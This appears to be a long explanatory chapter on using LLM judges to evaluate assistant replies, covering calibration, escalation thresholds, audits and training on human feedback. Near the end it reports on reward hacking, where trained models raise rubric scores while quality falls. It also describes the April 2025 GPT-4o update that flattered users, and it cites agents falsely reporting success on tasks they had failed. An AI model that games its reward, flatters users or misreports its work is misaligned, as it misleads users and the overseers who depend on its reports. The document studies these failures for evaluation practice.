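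LLMs may partly produce some of the labels that human raters submit. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviews of the same paper repeat each other more in the era of LLMs, in both content and wording. Overlap also rose among reviews that an AI detector didn't flag. The data can't prove that reviewers' use of LLMs caused the increase, but a team that pays for three independent labels should still make sure that its raters aren't all pasting the replies into the same chatbot.

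Models also find things that qualified people overlook. In one case from *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), two researchers were choosing studies for a literature review about time pressure in software teams. Both missed a study that was mainly about time pressure, and both LLMs found it. For *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human evaluator and several LLMs looked for mistakes in papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 found three errors in analysis or presentation that the evaluator missed, but all the models missed two wrongly drawn Venn diagrams and a mislabelled table that the evaluator caught.

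Preliminary results for the Peer Review Congress favour LLMs more clearly. LLM reviews of submissions to the medical journal *BMJ* scored an average of 4.12 for identifying a paper's strengths and weaknesses, compared with 2.70 for human reviews. The comparison covered only five papers and ten human reviews, and a second editor had not yet checked the ratings.

Some claims that an LLM judge beats human raters result from how researchers combine the raters' labels. If three raters give a reply 1, 3 and 5 out of 5, and the researchers treat the average of 3 as the correct score, a judge that gives every reply a 3 is exactly right, while two of the raters are off by two points. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which tested judges on software tasks, found that pooled labels often made LLM judges appear to match or surpass humans when the raters disagreed. A deployer should therefore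 look separately at the replies on which its raters agreed.

If a model is better than the available experts, comparing its verdicts with their labels counts some correct verdicts as errors. The hospital can check for this by having its specialists label the answers before they see the judge's verdicts, then read the judge's reasons wherever the two differ. In the screening study, some people changed their decision after the model's explanation pointed to something they had overlooked. Confirming a fault is often easier than finding it, so a pharmacist can check a warning about a drug interaction that they would never have spotted. This works only if the specialist has something to check the reason against, such as a drug reference or the patient's record. Without such a check, a fluent legal argument that invents its facts could also persuade a tired lawyer.

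### Taking responsibility for a release

Humans will still be needed for this last job even if LLM judges improve. Air Canada would have been just as liable for its chatbot's mistake even if a panel of eight LLMs had approved the chatbot first.

Turner makes a similar argument about journals. He accepts that AI reviews may now be better at helping authors improve a paper, but thinks an accountable person must still decide what to publish, because that is a judgment about what a field should read. A release decision also requires an accountable person's judgment. The returns manager might know from the corrected scores that about 80% of replies are good and that six in 100 conversations contain a false announcement of a refund. Whether that is acceptable in the week before Christmas depends on how many staff are free to deal with complaints and how much the shop is willing to pay out.

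The research gives hospitals little help with this. None of the 49 studies in the healthcare review addressed liability or how regulators would classify the judge, and only one described a judge in production use. Li and colleagues recommend keeping the validation evidence, an audit log and a record of every version of the judge, so that someone could later reconstruct why a release went ahead.

The person who signs doesn't have to be an expert rater, and in the hospital no one person could judge every specialty. But they need to know the judge's sensitivity and specificity on severe errors, and they should read some failures in full, because a 1% error rate is easier to approve than a particular patient's wrong dose. The record should include their name and the known errors they accepted.

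## Which responses should people review?

The shop knows from the corrected pass rate that about 2,000 of its 10,000 replies were bad, but it doesn't know which ones. Nobody has time to read all 10,000, so the shop has to choose the replies where a person's review is most likely to be useful.

### What a review is worth

Suppose a review costs *r*, a missed error costs *C*, and *p* is the chance that a reply is bad. A review is worthwhile when

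p × C > r, or p > r / C

If a review costs $5 and a missed error costs $500, the shop should review any reply with more than a 1% chance of being bad. If the error costs only $18 in refunds and complaints, the threshold is 28%, and most replies can go out unread. (Severity weights rank errors in a similar way, but this rule needs a price.)

The rule assumes that reviewers catch every error in time. If they catch only 80%, the 1% threshold rises to 1.25%. If the reply has already gone out, *C* should include only the harm that a late correction can still prevent, plus whatever the shop gains by fixing the cause of the error.

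For the hospital's worst errors, the threshold can be too low for any judge to meet. If a pharmacist's check costs $20 and a dosing error costs $1 million, the threshold is 0.002%, or one in 50,000. By the 3/n rule, showing that a group of answers is that safe would take 150,000 cases without an error. A pharmacist therefore has to check every dosing answer, or the assistant shouldn't give doses.

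### When to believe a judge's confidence

The rule requires a value of *p* for every reply, and the obvious source is the judge's own confidence. A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right. Suppose a judge rates some replies as good with 99.5% confidence, but only 95% of those verdicts are right. If each error costs $500, the shop would save $5 by skipping each review but take on an expected loss of $25.

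A model's accuracy is a poor guide to its calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 questions, found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated and that newer models were not always better than older ones. Prompting can improve calibration. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) warned LLM judges that they had been overconfident in the past and had them argue for both verdicts before choosing. On checks of factual accuracy, this reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's average calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%, still nearly four times the shop's 1% threshold.

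If errors are expensive, say $500 each, the shop might have to review replies even when the judge's confidence in its verdict is 100%. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict but no explanation. Verdicts with a probability of 100% were wrong 2.2% of the time, although some of those "errors" were probably mistakes in the benchmark's labels.

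The judge's confidence scores can be useful even if they are inaccurate, provided its wrong verdicts tend to get lower scores than its right ones. The shop can then use human labels to find out how often the judge is wrong above any given score.

### Setting the threshold with human labels

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) turns this into a procedure called selective evaluation. The judge decides a case only if it is confident enough, and otherwise passes it on. Jung and colleagues used the procedure to predict which of two responses people would prefer.

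1. **Measure confidence.** Put a few examples of one person's past choices in the prompt, and record the probability the judge gives to each response. Repeat this with examples from several other people, typically five in all, and average the probabilities. The higher average is the confidence, so it is low when these "simulated annotators" disagree.
2. **Collect human labels and set a limit.** Most of the experiments used 500 labelled cases. The limit, α, is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement between the judge and people.
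3. **Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999.** Count the disagreements among the cases that the judge accepts, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the true rate.
4. **Loosen the threshold in steps.** Stop when the upper bound passes α, and keep the last threshold that stayed within it.
5. **Escalate the rest to a stronger judge.** Its threshold is set in the same way, using only the cases that reach it. If the last judge isn't confident either, there is no automated verdict, and a person can take over.

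Here is how steps 3 and 4 might look for the shop's 200 labelled replies, using 90% upper bounds and a limit of 10%. The confidence figures are invented.

| Confidence required | Replies accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| 0.90 | 140 | 7 | 5.0% | 8.3% |
| 0.80 | 170 | 14 | 8.2% | 11.6% |
| None | 200 | 24 | 12.0% | 15.5% |

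The shop would choose 0.90, so the judge would decide 70% of replies and people would review the other 30%. At 0.80 the observed rate is still below 10%, but with so few labels the true rate could easily be higher.

In symbols, the guarantee is

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

where λ is the chosen threshold. This holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and δ is 0.1 in the shop's example. If the shop repeated the procedure with many new calibration sets, at least 90% of the thresholds it chose would keep disagreement on accepted replies to 10% or less.

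The guarantee assumes that new cases and the calibration set are drawn at random from the same source. Jung and colleagues tested one departure from this assumption by calibrating on responses from some models and testing on responses from others. They still met their targets in more than 90% of runs. They did not test new kinds of question, as when customers suddenly start asking about a trade-in scheme.

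On real chat conversations, the method reached 80% agreement with people while judging 79.1% of comparisons. GPT-4, the strongest judge in the test, agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every comparison. On summaries, the method met a 90% agreement target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs, judging 55.7% of comparisons on average. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence was at least 90% met the same target in only 42% of runs.

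Much of the benefit of simulated annotators seems to come from asking the model several times with different examples, rather than from real people's choices in those examples. When GPT-4 judged summaries, simulated annotators reduced calibration error from about 0.20 to 0.04. The error still fell to 0.08 when the researchers replaced the people's choices with random ones.

The leftover cases are also harder for people. Human annotators agreed with the majority 90% of the time on chat comparisons that the judges accepted, and 82% of the time on those the judges declined. One reviewer's verdict may not settle such a case, so the shop should allow time for a second opinion.

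### What a limit on disagreement leaves out

A limit on disagreement does not limit the share of bad replies that go out unread. In the shop's example, people called 40 of the 200 replies bad. If all seven disagreements above the 0.90 threshold were bad replies that the judge passed, 17.5% of the bad replies would go out unread. The hospital would therefore still need its separate limit on missed severe errors.

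The limit and the cost rule can also lead to different decisions. Lowering the shop's confidence threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 adds 30 replies with seven disagreements (23%). If each disagreement costs $18 and each review costs $5, the shop should accept these replies, because 23% is below its 28% cost threshold. The last 30 replies have ten disagreements (33%), so people should review them. Groups of 30 are too small to rely on, but a deployer that knows its costs should look at the error rate in each band of confidence as well as the average above a threshold.

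### Do the results hold for newer judges?

The judges in *Trust or Escalate* (Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo) are now old. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure with newer open models, ending with GPT-OSS-120B, and a target of 85% agreement. The procedure met the target in about 90% of runs on two datasets, but in only 74% and 47% on two others. A second set of judges did worse on all four datasets. Training a separate model to estimate confidence raised every success rate, but the lowest was still 43%.

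Jin and colleagues attribute the failures to confidence scores that did not always rise with agreement. Their calibration and test cases were random splits of the same data, so new kinds of case can't explain the failures. A deployer should therefore check its threshold on a second set of labelled cases, even if the threshold is safe in theory. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) also found that the link between confidence and agreement breaks down as the judge is given more candidates to choose from, and proposes having the judge make a shortlist first.

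The study of JEV, the most recent test of escalation, kept JEV's verdicts when its confidence was at least 90% and sent the other 31% of comparisons to GPT-6 Astra. JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, compared with about $12 for GPT-6. Together, the two models were right on 93.4% of 1,610 comparisons. GPT-6 alone was right on 92.5% and cost more than twice as much. In a live test on two harder sets of tasks, 74% of cases went to GPT-6. The pair matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly but saved only a quarter of the cost.

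Li and colleagues also tested ways to set the threshold with about 100 labels. They wanted to lose no more than two points of accuracy compared with GPT-6. When they chose the loosest threshold that seemed to meet this limit, the loss exceeded two points in 40% to 50% of trials. Using a pessimistic estimate of the loss, much like the upper bound in *Trust or Escalate*, reduced that share to about 5%. Setting a separate threshold for each type of task reduced it to under 1%.

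Confidence was useless when judges had to say whether a general answer contained invented facts, with no source to check it against. The three judges tested were right only 54% to 56% of the time, but their average confidence was over 90%, and JEV's was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong. No confidence threshold can fix this, so a person has to review such answers or the judge has to get evidence. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) automates the second option by having an unsure judge search the web and try again. The judge flags the case for a person only if it is still unsure.

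Escalating to another LLM also can't correct errors that both models make. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) looked at the errors JEV made with the most confidence. Other LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. A confidence threshold also wouldn't escalate most of these errors.

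### Why most flags can be false alarms

When bad replies are rare, even an accurate judge produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is bad, and the judge flags 95% of bad replies and 1% of good ones. Out of 100,000 replies:

| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged replies are bad, so the precision of the flags, meaning the share that are correct, is about 9%. Catching every bad reply would barely change the precision, because nearly all the flags are on good replies. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

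Flags with low precision can still be worth reviewing. Reviewing all 1,094 flagged replies at $5 each costs $5,470, or about $58 for each bad reply found. That is worthwhile if a missed error costs $500, but not if it costs $18. The cost rule gives the same answer, since the flags' 9% precision is above the 1% threshold for a $500 error and below the 28% threshold for an $18 error.

An LLM judge may also be a poor choice for flagging responses. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested ways to detect when agents reported success on tasks they had failed, a problem much like the shop's false announcements of refunds. When reviewers could check only 10% of cases, the best LLM judge found 13% of the false successes, barely more than a random choice would. A small classifier based on word counts found 72%, and half the cases it flagged were false successes. Where records exist,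 as they do for refunds, checking them with code should do better still.

### How MagicSchool reduced its false alarms

MagicSchool sells AI tools to schools, including lesson planners and chatbots for pupils. Its offline system uses 21 LLM evaluators to look for failures such as unsafe replies to distressed pupils, false facts and excessive praise. Analysts read the flags and decide whether to change the product. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how false alarms came to dominate this work. In six months, the evaluators flagged 140,000 failures, 94% of which a second judge could not confirm. After a vendor upgraded one judge model, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and staff had to work out that the product hadn't changed.

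The team made three changes.

- **Unanimous panels.** The same judge grades a reply up to five times and flags it only if every run fails it. The panel stops at the first pass, so most replies still cost about as much as a single run.
- **A different judge for each job.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled most questions of tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 most checks of structure and mathematics.
- **Softer rubrics.** Many evaluators now flag only failures that are unambiguous or that dominate the reply. For example, three phrases of praise close together used to count as sycophancy. The new rubric requires at least five, and the praise must visibly crowd out the teaching.

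On 2,482 artificial test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and precision rose from 0.6% to 49%. The evaluators also caught all 570 egregious failures the team had planted in a separate test set. Before the changes, one evaluator had caught only 73% of its planted cases.

These figures are consistent with how rare failures were. The 21 evaluators gave about 52,000 verdicts on the test cases, and people confirmed 43 failures, or about one per 1,200 verdicts. The false-alarm rate fell from about 7.6% to 0.09%. At that failure rate, the lower false-alarm rate means that about half of the flags are real failures.

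The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The team tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases, so precision may be lower on new ones. They also checked the 4,002 old flags partly with fixed rules and the 88 new ones entirely by hand, which could have made the old system look worse than it was. The study can't show how much each change helped, although the team thinks the rubrics mattered most. For three critical evaluators, running the judge three times instead of once reduced flags by only about 40%, so it must often have repeated its false alarms.

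Requiring unanimity suits judges that are too strict. It would have worsened the results of the lenient judges of Python feedback, which did best when a minority could reject. It also suits an offline queue better than a live filter. If a judge has an 80% chance of catching a moderately bad reply on each run and the runs are independent, all five runs will catch it only 33% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues say the rule would not be appropriate for screening replies before pupils see them.

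### Why planted failures are not enough

A perfect score on planted failures shows that the evaluators still catch obvious failures. It is weak evidence of how many real failures they miss, because the team dropped every borderline case and kept only cases on which several LLM judges agreed with the human reviewers. That second filter removed many of the cases that a judge would be likely to miss. Staff wrote the unsafe replies to distressed pupils by hand and did not filter them this way.

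The samples were also small, with between 12 and 79 planted cases per evaluator. Catching 12 out of 12 is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%, even for failures as obvious as these.

Planted errors can also give a misleading count of false alarms, because the labels cover only those errors. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people reviewed 25 flags on answers without the planted error. None was clearly a false alarm, and 22 marked a different, real error.

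MagicSchool used to include random samples of real conversations in its tests, but stopped because failures were too rare to affect the results. It now relies on users to report kinds of failure that its tests don't cover. This makes sense for tuning the evaluators, but a pupil who is told something false may not know to report it.

### Auditing replies that nobody flagged

A deployer has to review a random sample of the replies that its judge passed to learn what the judge misses. This takes fairly little reviewing when errors are common. Suppose the shop's judge fails 1,600 of the 10,000 replies, and staff confirm that 1,200 of these are bad. They then read 300 of the 8,400 that passed and find 29 bad ones.

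estimated missed replies = 8,400 × 29 / 300 ≈ 810

specificity = 1,200 / (1,200 + 810) ≈ 0.60

The sampling error puts the specificity between about 0.52 and 0.69. At $5 each, the 300 extra reviews cost $1,500.

An audit of this size shows much less when errors are rare. In the base-rate example, reading 300 of the 98,906 unflagged replies would probably find no bad ones. By the 3/n rule, up to 1% of the unflagged replies could still be bad. That is nearly 1,000 replies, compared with the 95 that the judge caught. Even reviewing 3,000 replies and finding none bad, at a cost of $15,000, would show only that the judge catches at least about half of the bad replies.

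A small audit is still worthwhile because it can reveal a common kind of failure that the judge doesn't detect. It is also one of the few ways to find errors that the judge makes with high confidence and other LLMs repeat. The hospital can audit more of the answers where a missed error would do the most harm, such as those about patients with kidney disease, as long as it records each group's sampling rate and weights the results accordingly.

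Reviewers should see the audited and flagged replies mixed together, without the judge's verdicts, just as when they label a calibration set. The shop should store the labels for the two groups separately, though, because it has to weight them before adding them to the calibration set.

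## How do ratings feed back into a better model?

Suppose a reviewer finds another reply telling a customer they have 30 days to return a December purchase, when the policy allows 45. The shop can send that customer a correction in a minute, but preventing the same mistake in future replies could take anything from adding a line to the prompt to retraining the model. Larger changes need far more feedback and can make other answers worse.

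| Repair | Feedback it needs | When it is worth the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the policy page, the search or the prompt | A few failures, with records of what the model saw | Nearly always the first thing to try |
| Give the assistant a tool | A rule that code can apply | When there is one right answer, such as a date |
| Add a regression test | One failure and its right answer | Always |
| Fine-tune on corrected answers | Usually hundreds of good replies | For stable habits that a prompt doesn't produce, or to make a cheaper model good enough |
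| Train on preferences | Often thousands of comparisons | For qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as tone |
| Train against a rubric | A tested rubric, many questions and an accurate judge | For several qualities at once, when there is no single right answer |

### Finding the part that failed

A wrong deadline can come from the search as well as the model. Suppose the records for the manager's 14 wrong deadlines show that the search didn't return the paragraph about holiday purchases in nine cases, the model had the paragraph but didn't use it in three, and the model miscounted the days in two. The shop could repair the search and add an instruction to the prompt. But a tool that calculates the date from the order record could fix all 14, because the model would only have to repeat the date. When the policy changed, someone would update the tool without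 having to change the model.

*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of tracing at the chip maker NVIDIA. Staff there use an internal assistant in which one model, the router, sends each question to one of seven specialised parts. For example, it sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the part that covers public holidays, which couldn't answer it. Of the 495 thumbs-down ratings in the first three months, the team traced 26 (5%) to the router and an estimated 3% to a step that rewords questions. They repaired both, but more than 90% of the complaints had other causes, so the failures that are easiest to diagnose may not be the most common.

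The team also used an LLM judge to look for routing errors. It flagged 140 cases, of which 32 were real. (The paper says that the judge detected errors at a rate of 77%, but on these figures 77% is the share of its flags that were wrong.)

Whatever the repair, the shop should turn the failure into a regression test, which is a stored case with a known answer that a program reruns after every change. It should also test similar cases, such as a purchase made the day before the holiday period starts and an item that the extension doesn't cover. Otherwise a new prompt could pass even if it made the model answer "45 days" to every customer.

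### Fine-tuning on corrected answers

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In its simplest form, each example is a customer's message with a good reply, and training makes that reply more likely. If the shop used only its corrected December replies, the model might learn to say "45 days" in June. Even a balanced set would teach it a number that the shop may change next year. Fine-tuning suits habits that should last, such as answering in the first sentence or calling the date tool before replying.

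Fine-tuning can also make a smaller model good enough. NVIDIA's original router, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), sent 96% of questions to the right part of the system. A version with 8 billion parameters was right 14% of the time without further training, 86% with prompt tuning and 96% after fine-tuning on about 400 examples. It took 0.08 seconds per question, compared with 0.26 for the large one. Fine-tuning therefore saved time and money but did not improve on the original's accuracy. The 96% may overstate both models' accuracy, because most of the "correct" answers seem to be the old router's choices on questions where users were satisfied.

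Training a model on one task can make it worse at another. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), fine-tuning a small model on example answers raised its score on the health benchmark HealthBench from 26.1 to 35.1, but its score on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, fell from 65.2 to 59.5. The shop's regression tests should therefore cover tasks the assistant already does well.

### Training on preferences

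Some faults are hard to correct by hand. The manager may struggle to write the ideal reply to an angry customer but can easily say which of two replies is better. A reward model learns to predict such choices by giving each reply a score, *r*. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

To fit the scores, training minimises the average over all compared pairs of

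loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the preferred reply scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the model predicts the person's choice with 73% confidence and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the confidence is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising the scores of preferred replies relative to rejected ones.

The LLM then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. The full objective includes a penalty for changing too much:

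average reward − β × KL divergence from the original model

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for different replies have moved, and β sets the price of moving them.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that the model which maximises this objective already contains the reward. For any reply, the reward equals β times the log of how much more likely the new model is to write it than the original model, plus a term that depends only on the question. That term cancels when two replies answer the same question, so the comparisons can train the LLM directly:

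loss = −log σ(β × [log(new/original) for the preferred reply − log(new/original) for the rejected reply])

Here "new" and "original" are the probabilities that each model gives to the reply. Training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with the largest adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. DPO is simpler than the usual reinforcement learning because the model doesn't have to write new replies during training, and it did at least as well in tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

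Both methods learn which reply won but not why. If the replies with the right deadline also tend to be longer, the model may learn to write longer replies. The shop would also need many comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Those models were from the GPT-3 generation, and newer ones may need fewer, but the shop's 200 labelled replies would be a weak basis for training.

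### Turning a rubric into a reward

A rubric can supply a reward without thousands of new human choices. An LLM judge checks each criterion, and a program adds up the results:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

The shop's five severity weights add up to 22. A reply whose only fault is a wrong deadline (weight 5) scores 17/22, or 0.77, and one whose only fault is a buried answer (weight 1) scores 21/22, or 0.95. Without weights, both would score 0.80, and training would not favor either one.

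In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several replies to the same question, and training favours those with above-average rewards. If every reply gets the deadline wrong, the model learns nothing from the deadline criterion on that question, because no reply scored better on it than the others.

The reward can also guide changes to a prompt, which takes fewer resources than training. Ryan and colleagues tried this on an airline assistant using AutoMetrics, their method for inferring metrics from ratings. With its original prompt, the assistant solved 60% of 25 test tasks. They ran it eight times on each of 25 other tasks, and AutoMetrics used the successes and failures to produce three metrics. An optimiser then rewrote the prompt over 2,000 trial runs, keeping changes that raised the score.

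| Score that guided the optimiser | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (original prompt) | 60% |
| Whether each task really succeeded | 68% ± 11 |
| AutoMetrics | 72% ± 6 |

The two optimised prompts differed by one task in 25, so they did about equally well. AutoMetrics had learned from the true record of success, so the test shows that learned metrics can stand in for a reliable signal. It doesn't show that they would work as well if learned from a few inconsistent human ratings.

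In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) used ratings as rewards to train models. HealthBench has physician-written criteria for every conversation, but hiring physicians to write them for each new training question would cost too much. The researchers therefore grouped similar criteria from the benchmark's health-data tasks and reduced them to 29 reusable ones, such as not inventing clinical information. An LLM selected the relevant criteria for each question, about 11 or 12 on average. A judge then gave +1 for each desirable criterion a response met and −1 for each harmful one that applied, and the reward was the average.

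GPT-4.1 used the physicians' original criteria to grade the models on conversations they had not trained on. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.345 with Health-SCORE, 0.321 with rubrics that an LLM had written for each question, and 0.278 with a single instruction to be helpful. Applying all 29 criteria to every question, instead of only the relevant ones, gave a score of just 0.051. The answers also became shorter, averaging 364 tokens (pieces of words) compared with 683 for the original model.

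The grading was less independent than it sounds, because the 29 criteria seem to come from the rubrics of all 477 conversations in that part of the benchmark, including those used for testing. CSEDB, a Chinese medical benchmark with its own criteria, was a better test, and Health-SCORE did best there too. However, all its criteria counted equally, so a dangerous drug recommendation was penalized no more than any other harmful item.

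Putting the selected criteria in the prompt also improved GPT-5's responses without any training. Its accuracy score rose from 0.64 to 0.69, and its score for taking account of context rose from 0.23 to 0.50. A deployer with a good rubric should try this first.

### A feedback loop in customer support

Airbnb collected feedback as part of its support staff's ordinary work. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which 40 staff answered customers' messages with the help of an LLM. For each case, the LLM suggested two replies. The staff member chose the better one, said whether they would use it and why, marked which of the retrieved documents were relevant, and added any that were missing. Each person labelled about 11 cases a day, and the pilot collected more than 5,000. The new process cut the time needed to update the models from three months to weeks.

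| Measure | Original system | Trained on separately collected labels | Trained on labels from live work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Correctness | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |
| Overlap with the sources people cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |

People preferred the new system's replies in 60% of comparisons and the original's in 33%. The test cases came from the live labelling, which may favour the system trained on it, and models produced the helpfulness scores. The separately collected labels also produced more than half of the gain in correctness. The clearest benefit of the loop is speed, which matters when policies change every season.

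In a separate comparison, Zhao and colleagues found that training on the replies staff clearly preferred raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered overlap with the cited sources from 0.123 to 0.109. When they kept only the preferred replies that staff had also used, helpfulness was 0.718 and overlap rose to 0.137. Staff are probably more careful when they are about to send a reply than when they are only saying which one they like.

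Labelling during the conversation improved only the reports of missing documents. Reviewers agreed with 76.5% of those reports when staff made them immediately, and with 63.9% when staff waited until the case was over. The shop's staff could therefore flag a missing holiday paragraph when they notice it and add the other labels when they are less busy.

### What users reward

NVIDIA's assistant received 1,224 ratings in three months, or roughly one for every 20 answers at about 2,000 questions a week. The team thinks users are more likely to report bad answers than good ones, yet 60% of the ratings were thumbs-up. Because the users who rate answers are not a random sample, the true share of good answers could be well above or below 60%.

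Users also give ratings before they know whether the answer was right. If the assistant tells a customer they have 45 days to return an item when they have only 30, the customer will probably be pleased, and will complain only weeks later when the shop refuses the return. A model trained only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could therefore learn to overstate return deadlines.

| Signal | Who gives it | What it tends to reward | When it arrives |
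|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | A small, self-selected group | Pleasant and agreeable replies | At once |
| Ending the chat or asking again | Nearly everyone | Replies that end the conversation, right or wrong | Within minutes |
| A return that goes smoothly or ends in a dispute | Customers who act on the reply | Correct information | After days or weeks |
| Choices by support staff | Staff on the case | Replies they can send | The same day, if built into their work |
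| Labels from trained raters | People the shop chooses | Whatever the rubric asks for | When the shop pays for them |

The shop can use thumbs-down ratings to decide which replies to read. A trained rater should say what was wrong with them before anyone trains a model on the result.

### The update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

OpenAI has trained a model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early view of the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on the ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal,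 which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

Before release, offline evaluations were positive, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and did not single out sycophancy. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The company gave the evaluation and A/B test results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update.

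The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behaviour problems could block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and planned an optional trial phase in which users could give feedback before a release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

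OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates the thumbs reward, so we can't tell how much of the change it caused. The A/B test was still a poor check on that reward, because users' approval was part of both the training signal and the test. A team that trained on thumbs ratings and then released whichever version got more thumbs-up would have the same problem.

### How a score can rise while quality falls

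*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + the judge's biases + noise

The biases include a preference for long or flattering answers. If adding length raises the score more easily than getting facts right, training will produce longer replies. Researchers call this reward hacking, or overoptimisation when the score comes from a learned reward model.

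Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2022. Human labels were too expensive, so a large reward model played the part of the humans and smaller ones learned to imitate it. As training pushed up the imitation's score, the score from the "human" model first rose and then fell. When the researchers simply generated *n* replies and kept the one that the imitation scored highest, the "human" score followed

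d × (α − β × d)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and grows with *n*. In this formula, α is the initial benefit and β is how quickly the imitation's errors catch up. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of about 150 replies gives the highest quality, 1.0, while picking the best of 60,000 gives only 0.66. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. DPO doesn't avoid it, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found, even though it has no separate reward model.

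Rubrics have the same weakness. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong LLM judge. A panel of three leading models then checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of these at the start of training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

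Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They passed a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one, treated something the answer only implied as if it were stated, or accepted a related point as the right one. If a shop puts "the deadline and any exceptions" in one criterion, the first kind of mistake becomes more likely.

A better judge solved only part of the problem. After researchers trained a model on medical questions with the strong judge, the panel of LLMs preferred it to the untrained model on 85.8% of questions when grading with the rubric. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The rubric is a plausible reason, since about 90% of its weight rewarded answers for including something and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.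 However, the LLMs on the panel may share biases, and the researchers trained each version only once.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal on criteria that reflect physician consensus. Training a small model against ordinary rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the consensus criteria, which training never used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, including one against burying a referral in text.

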